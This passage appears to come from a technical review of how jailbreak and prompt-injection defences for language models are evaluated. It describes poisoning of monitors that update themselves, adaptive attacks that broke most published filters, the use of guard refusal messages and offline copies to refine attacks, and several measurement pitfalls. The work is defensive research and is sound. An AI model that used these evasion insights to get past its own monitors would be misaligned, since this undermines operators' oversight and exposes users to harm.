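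Operators can also keep the original monitor running alongside the current one. Prompts that the original flags but the current version passes show where updates have made the defence more lenient. If there are 500 of these in a million prompts, people can read them all. This would expose an attacker who had gradually trained the monitor to stop flagging certain prompts, but not a new attack that the original also missed. The comparison becomes less useful as legitimate traffic changes and harmless disagreements become more common. Helm and colleagues also point out that an attacker who is already active during the reference period can influence the standard used for comparison.

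Auditing labels before they enter the training data addresses echoes directly, because a careful reviewer's label does not come from an earlier version of the monitor. Random audits work well only against large-scale poisoning. If an attacker has planted 100 examples among 10,000 new ones, a reviewer who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one, but the chance falls to 26% if the attacker has planted only ten. Reviewers can improve the odds by concentrating on prompts where monitors disagree or where one account has supplied many similar examples. However, the audit should not decide which other prompts the monitor trains on, because detection fell when Piet and colleagues trained only on uncertain cases.

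If an audit finds poisoning, the operator can roll the monitor back to an earlier version. This requires an archive of every version and a record of which prompts went into it. Rollback works well after a sudden attack, when last week's version is still sound. A slow attack may have begun months before anyone noticed, and returning to a version from before it began also discards everything the monitor has since learned about real jailbreaks. The operator can instead remove the suspect examples and retrain on the rest, but only if the audit can identify them.

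## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Most of the experiments described so far used attacks that were not tailored to the defence. An attacker who studies a defence usually does better, so a success rate means little without a description of the attacker. Researchers use at least five kinds of test, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest for the defence.

### Five tests

A fixed-set test uses a collection of existing attacks, or runs published attack methods without tailoring them to the defence. A good result shows that the defence stops attacks like those tested. If the defence was trained on data from the same source, it may only have learned to recognise the style of those attacks.

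For a held-out test, researchers leave a whole family of attacks, such as every attack that uses a cipher, out of the training data and then test the defence on that family. A defence that does well has learned something that different families share. But the researchers choose which family to leave out, whereas a real attacker keeps trying different attacks until one works.

In a time-ordered test, researchers train a defence on prompts up to a certain date and test it on later ones, as in the study of weekly self-training on jailbreaks from 2023. A good result shows that the defence copes with changes that really happened, but not how it would perform against people who target it specifically, since the attackers in the old data had other targets.

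In a frozen-monitor test, the attacker sends prompts to the defended system, sees the result and revises the attack, while the defence stays the same. A good result for the defence shows that this attacker failed with the budget and information it had. Another attacker may still succeed, and a monitor that updates in real use may do better or worse than its frozen copy.

In a live-update test, the monitor also learns during the attack. The attacker can then exploit this learning, for instance by planting misleading examples. A good result applies to the defence as it would actually run, but each run depends on what the attacker happened to send earlier, so researchers need to repeat the test.

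The table places defences from earlier sections by the hardest of these tests that they faced.

| Hardest test | Defences |
|---|---|
| Fixed set | SENTRY, semantic entropy probes, LightDefense, MirrorShield, truncated polynomial classifiers, calibrated deferral routing, MTK with a recalibrated threshold, SafeDream, session limits replayed on Gandalf recordings, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov drift alarm |
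| Held-out | Persist-3 and SR-DKW, AdaptiveGuard, rapid response (altered versions of known attacks), separate limits for each argument role in a tool call |
| Time-ordered | Weekly self-training, active monitoring |
| Frozen monitor | Llama Guard, WildGuard and Gradient Cuff, alarms based on disagreement between two monitors, Constitutional Classifiers++, CRISP (repeated attempts only), the mixture monitor, GuardrailAgent's prompt check |
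| Live update | The rewriter that learns from refusals |

Most of the defences that rely on uncertainty are in the top row. One exception is the alarm based on disagreement between two monitors, which an attacker could sometimes avoid by optimising against both. Chang and colleagues also tried to make GuardrailAgent's prompt check give uncertain answers. They did not reliably succeed, but they used only standard injection patterns, so a more determined attacker might do better.

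### Unfamiliar datasets and attack families

A detector can pass a fixed-set test by learning which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin (2026) measured this effect in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 105,000 prompts from public datasets. Of the 17 datasets in the main test, six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A classifier could label prompts from any of these 11 datasets correctly by recognising the dataset's formatting, without recognising an attack.

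Fomin, of the security company Zenity, trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The probes had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. When Fomin instead tested the probes on each dataset after training them only on the others, the AUROC over all 17 datasets fell to 0.912. A randomly chosen harmless prompt therefore scored above a randomly chosen attack about 9% of the time, up from 0.4%. On three other models, the AUROC fell by 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

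Part of the drop may come from combining the scores of 17 separately trained probes, which need not share a scale. However, accuracy at a fixed threshold also fell, by 1 to 25 points on the six datasets that allowed a comparison. It was also hard to predict which unfamiliar data the probes would handle badly. On one set of injections aimed at agents, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% and the probe for a small Qwen model caught none. Seven standard remedies changed overall accuracy by −1.75 to +0.7 points.

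Leaving out a dataset may not leave out a family of attacks, because the same kind of attack may appear in another dataset. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested on families that were absent from the training data. It alternated between an attacking program, which collects and refines jailbreak strategies, and a guard model that trains on the results. The guard let through 54% of attacks from the unfamiliar families at the stage when the attacker had 50 strategies, and 26% when the attacker had 200. When the pool stayed at 50 strategies, the final figure was 49%, so more varied training attacks helped against new families.

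### Attacks on a frozen monitor

Frozen-monitor tests vary greatly in difficulty. In their survey of guardrails, Wang and colleagues tested 13 configurations against nine attacks. GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict, performed best on average. When applied to prompts, it lowered the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 23.7% to 13.5%.

That average includes X-Teaming, which succeeded in 92% of cases, about as often as without a guard. Across the other eight attacks, GuardReasoner reduced the success rate from 15.2% to 3.7%. Two of those eight, TAP and LLM-Fuzzer, also adjust their prompts during the attack, and they succeeded in only 3% and 1% of cases. A defence that blocks most attempts by one adaptive attacker can therefore give almost no protection against another.

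In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported much harder tests in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 defences using four families of methods: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search guided by a language model, and human red-teaming in a contest with over 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the 12 had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

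| Kind of defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Special instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: over 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: 100%; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Filtering models | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: over 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | MELON: 95%; Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case |

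These percentages come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Comparing them with the results for fixed attacks is more informative. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents, succeeded only about 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

The filtering models most resemble the monitors in this reference. Three are fine-tuned text classifiers, and the fourth, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google product. After each attempt, the automated search received the filter's verdict and confidence score. Human participants also produced 123 successful injections under the strictest setting. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary workplace messages, so the filters could not have flagged them without raising many more false alarms.

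A commercial service would normally hide its confidence scores, so this attacker is better informed than most. Hiding them helps less when the filter can be downloaded, because an attacker can run a private copy and read the scores.

None of the 12 defences, as Nasr and colleagues describe them, acts on calibrated uncertainty or updates itself during an attack. Model Armor could be an exception, since its workings are not public. The study therefore does not directly measure uncertainty-aware or dynamic defences, but it gives a reason to doubt the very low attack success rates reported for them in tests on fixed sets of attacks.

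MELON runs the protected model twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request in its place, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. Like an uncertainty alarm based on two monitors' scores, it depends on a comparison that the attacker may learn to control. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge.

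Testing a defence only with automated attacks can also make it look stronger than it is. On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

More recent papers have begun to include attackers who respond to the finished defence. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) describes a guard for agents that can load *skills*, which are add-on instructions. After completing the guard, the researchers ran their attack program against it again, with three rounds of refinement. Attacks on privacy and data flow succeeded 8.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% without the guard. Attacks on the integrity of a skill's specification succeeded 43.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% without the guard, so an attacker who is free to choose would use these.

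A defence can also help the attacker by explaining its refusals. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied a guard that checks an agent's actions and writes a message whenever it rejects one. The message can help an honest user's agent correct a mistake, but an attacker who reads it learns what to change. With a fixed, uninformative message, attacks succeeded in 30.3% of scenarios. When the guard wrote explanations using only general instructions, they succeeded in 39.3%. After the guard practised against an attacker who read every message, its explanations no longer gave the attacker much help. Attacks succeeded in 31.1% of scenarios, and agents under attack completed 68.4% of users' legitimate tasks, compared with 58.6% with the fixed message.

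These results come from a single training run of each version, but they show that a test of a frozen monitor should specify what the attacker can see, including refusal messages, scores and the outcomes of earlier attempts.

### When both sides adapt

The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes co-evolution as a loop in which new attacks reshape the defence and the improved defence changes which attacks succeed. Several recent systems adapt both attacks and defence in such a loop during training, but they freeze the guard for the final test, which makes it a frozen-monitor test.

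The training loops still show how the contest between attackers and guards develops. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, later guards resisted earlier attackers better, but an attacker with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the guard from the 50-strategy stage. Man and colleagues updated their guard four times. The average success rate of all their attackers fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after one update and 32.7% after two, then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. Each new attacker gained a few percentage points against the guard it faced. These measurements used the same 65 task pairs as training, and each pair accounts for about 1.5 percentage points, so the later changes may be noise. The early improvement is much larger than that, and later updates brought no comparable improvement.

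*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a live-update test. Its defence keeps the protected model's weights fixed. After each conversation or task, a judge decides whether the agent did something harmful. If so, the system writes a general rule from the failure and stores it. In later tasks, it adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions. Under the paper's general protocol, the rule store starts empty and grows throughout a benchmark.

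Two attack programs, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, refined their prompts using the defended agent's replies. The table gives their success rates against that agent and against the best of four other defences.

| Protected model | Attack | No defence | Best other defence | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
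| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The defence did best in all six comparisons, but its advantage was large mainly on DeepSeek, the model easiest to attack. On Kimi K3, it beat the next best defence by less than four points. Tests of the rewriter that learns from refusals show the value of updating more clearly, because its developers ran the same attacks with and without live updates. The updates lowered the attacks' success rate on all three protected models.

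The attackers in both studies manipulated prompts but did not target the learning process. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) lists weaknesses that a more ambitious attacker could target. A system that stores past attacks must encounter an attack before learning from it, and may then fail to recognise variations. AdaptiveGuard updates only when a prompt looks unusual, so harmful content that resembles ordinary traffic may never trigger an update. Self-Evolving Defense has a similar weakness because its judge uses the same underlying model as the agent. If both misclassify a harmful task as harmless, the system stores nothing.

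The simulations of slow attacks on a moving baseline exploited the fact that the defence keeps learning, but the attack followed a preset schedule. A full live-update test would let the attacker choose both the prompts and the pace, and would run the same attacker with the same budget against a frozen copy of the defence for comparison.

### What the numbers measure

Detection rates can be compared fairly only at the same false positive rate. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four differently worded instructions for detecting indirect injections. One version caught 11% of injections and flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts. Another caught 93%, but mostly by flagging more prompts overall, including 18.9% of the harmless ones. At a false positive rate of 3.5%, the best usable wording caught 46.0% of injections and Fomin's probe caught 68.2%.

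A monitor's miss rate also differs from the success rate of attacks on the whole system. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard missed 70.4% of attacks when it read prompts, but only 22.7% of all attacks succeeded, because the protected model refused many of those the guard missed. The success rate was barely higher without a guard, so it was low mostly because of the model's refusals. Attacks could succeed far more often if the same guard protected a model that refuses less.

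Success per session or per target measures an attacker's chances better than success per prompt, because attackers can try repeatedly. Man and colleagues allowed five attempts at each scenario and counted any success. With their best guard, attacks succeeded in 14.1% of scenarios where a legitimate user was present, averaged over three agents, compared with 78.4% without a guard. The guarded success rate per attempt could be between 2.8%, if only one of the five attempts worked in each scenario where an attack succeeded, and 14.1%, if all five did.

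Different attack budgets can also distort comparisons between fixed and adaptive attacks. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no guard, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, while Man and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded in 66% to 74% of scenarios. But the adaptive attacker had five attempts instead of one and could alter the user's message, so adaptation may explain only part of the difference.

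For a defence that updates, the delay before it detects an attack matters as much as the average attack success rate. Suppose a new attack succeeds 90% of the time for its first 50 prompts, until the monitor learns to recognise it, and 1% of the time for the next 950. Its overall success rate is about 5.5%, the same as against a static monitor that always misses 5.5% of attack prompts. But an attacker who needs only one success will probably get it on the first attempt against the updating monitor. If the attacker switches to another new method every 50 prompts, the success rate stays at 90%. Researchers should therefore report how many attacks succeed before the defence responds, and include cases where it never responds, because an average delay that leaves those cases out can get shorter when the monitor misses the hardest attacks altogether.

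A defence can refuse harmless users' prompts, end their sessions or leave their tasks unfinished, and how often it does so can change during an attack. For an agent based on Qwen3-Next-80B, Man and colleagues' guard reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed in normal use from 81.8% to 80.1%. Under attack, it raised that share from 73.8% to 86.1%, because the attacks often derailed the unguarded agent. A dynamic defence could instead disrupt more legitimate tasks under attack than in normal use if the attack made it stricter for everyone, so researchers need to measure the effect on harmless users in both conditions.

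Combining these costs in one score can hide how well a guardrail stops attacks. Wang and colleagues ranked guardrails by giving equal weight to attack success, missed attacks, delay, memory use and false positives. GuardReasoner came last when used to check prompts, although it had the lowest attack success rate. It ranked below SmoothLLM, which runs the model on altered copies of each prompt, even though attacks succeeded more often with SmoothLLM (30.3%) than with no guardrail.

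Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes a guard that reduced attack success from 36.0% to 4.6%, and explains why readers should not compare this with a fall from 36.5% to 2.3% in another paper. The researchers behind the other result retrained the protected model, which a separate guard cannot do. Their method reduced the success rate of a multi-turn attack only from 94.9% to 85.4%.

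When every attack in a test fails, the result still needs an upper bound on the success rate. By the Clopper–Pearson formula described earlier, 300 independent attempts that all fail are compatible with a success rate of about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a persistent attacker would have a 95% chance of at least one success in another 300 attempts. If the 300 attempts were 30 variations on each of ten ideas, and variations on one idea always succeed or fail together, the effective number of attempts is ten and the bound rises to 26%. The bound also applies only to the attacker who made the attempts, and someone with better ideas or more information could succeed every time.

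### Unlimited attackers and the value of delay

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it took. Security researchers commonly assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that a weak test does not make a defence seem strong. By this standard, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day is not secure. Nasr and colleagues make an exception for problems like those in cryptography, which no available computer could solve.

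Sharing also makes a large initial effort less of an obstacle. If an attacker spends 30 hours finding a reusable jailbreak and gives it to 1,000 people, that is less than two minutes of work per person. When a single disclosure of information could cause serious harm, the operator has to worry about the most capable attacker.

Many attackers have less skill and patience, however, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can be useful against them. Combined defences in the Gandalf game greatly increased the number of prompts successful players needed, and the one serious vulnerability in the production version of Constitutional Classifiers++ took 30 hours to find. Longer searches also give session limits and drift alarms more evidence.

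Delaying an attacker is especially useful when the operator can repair the defence. Suppose an attacker needs 30 hours to find a working attack, the operator needs 10 hours to notice and fix it, and the attacker then has to start again. The system is vulnerable for 10 of every 40 hours, or 25% of the time. If the attacker needs only one hour, the system is vulnerable for 10 of every 11 hours, or 91% of the time. Two defences that would both fail against an unlimited attacker may therefore provide quite different protection in practice.

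This advantage shrinks if the operator doesn't notice successful attacks, or if a small change gets an old attack past the repair. It also shrinks if the attacker can search for attacks on a private copy of the monitor, because the service then receives only the finished attack. The most useful evaluation would report success rates under several limits on the number of attempts and state whether the attempts were made on the live service. If an attack succeeded 2% of the time within ten attempts and 95% within 10,000, a session limit could stop most attackers who had to search on the service, but would do little against one who had already searched elsewhere.
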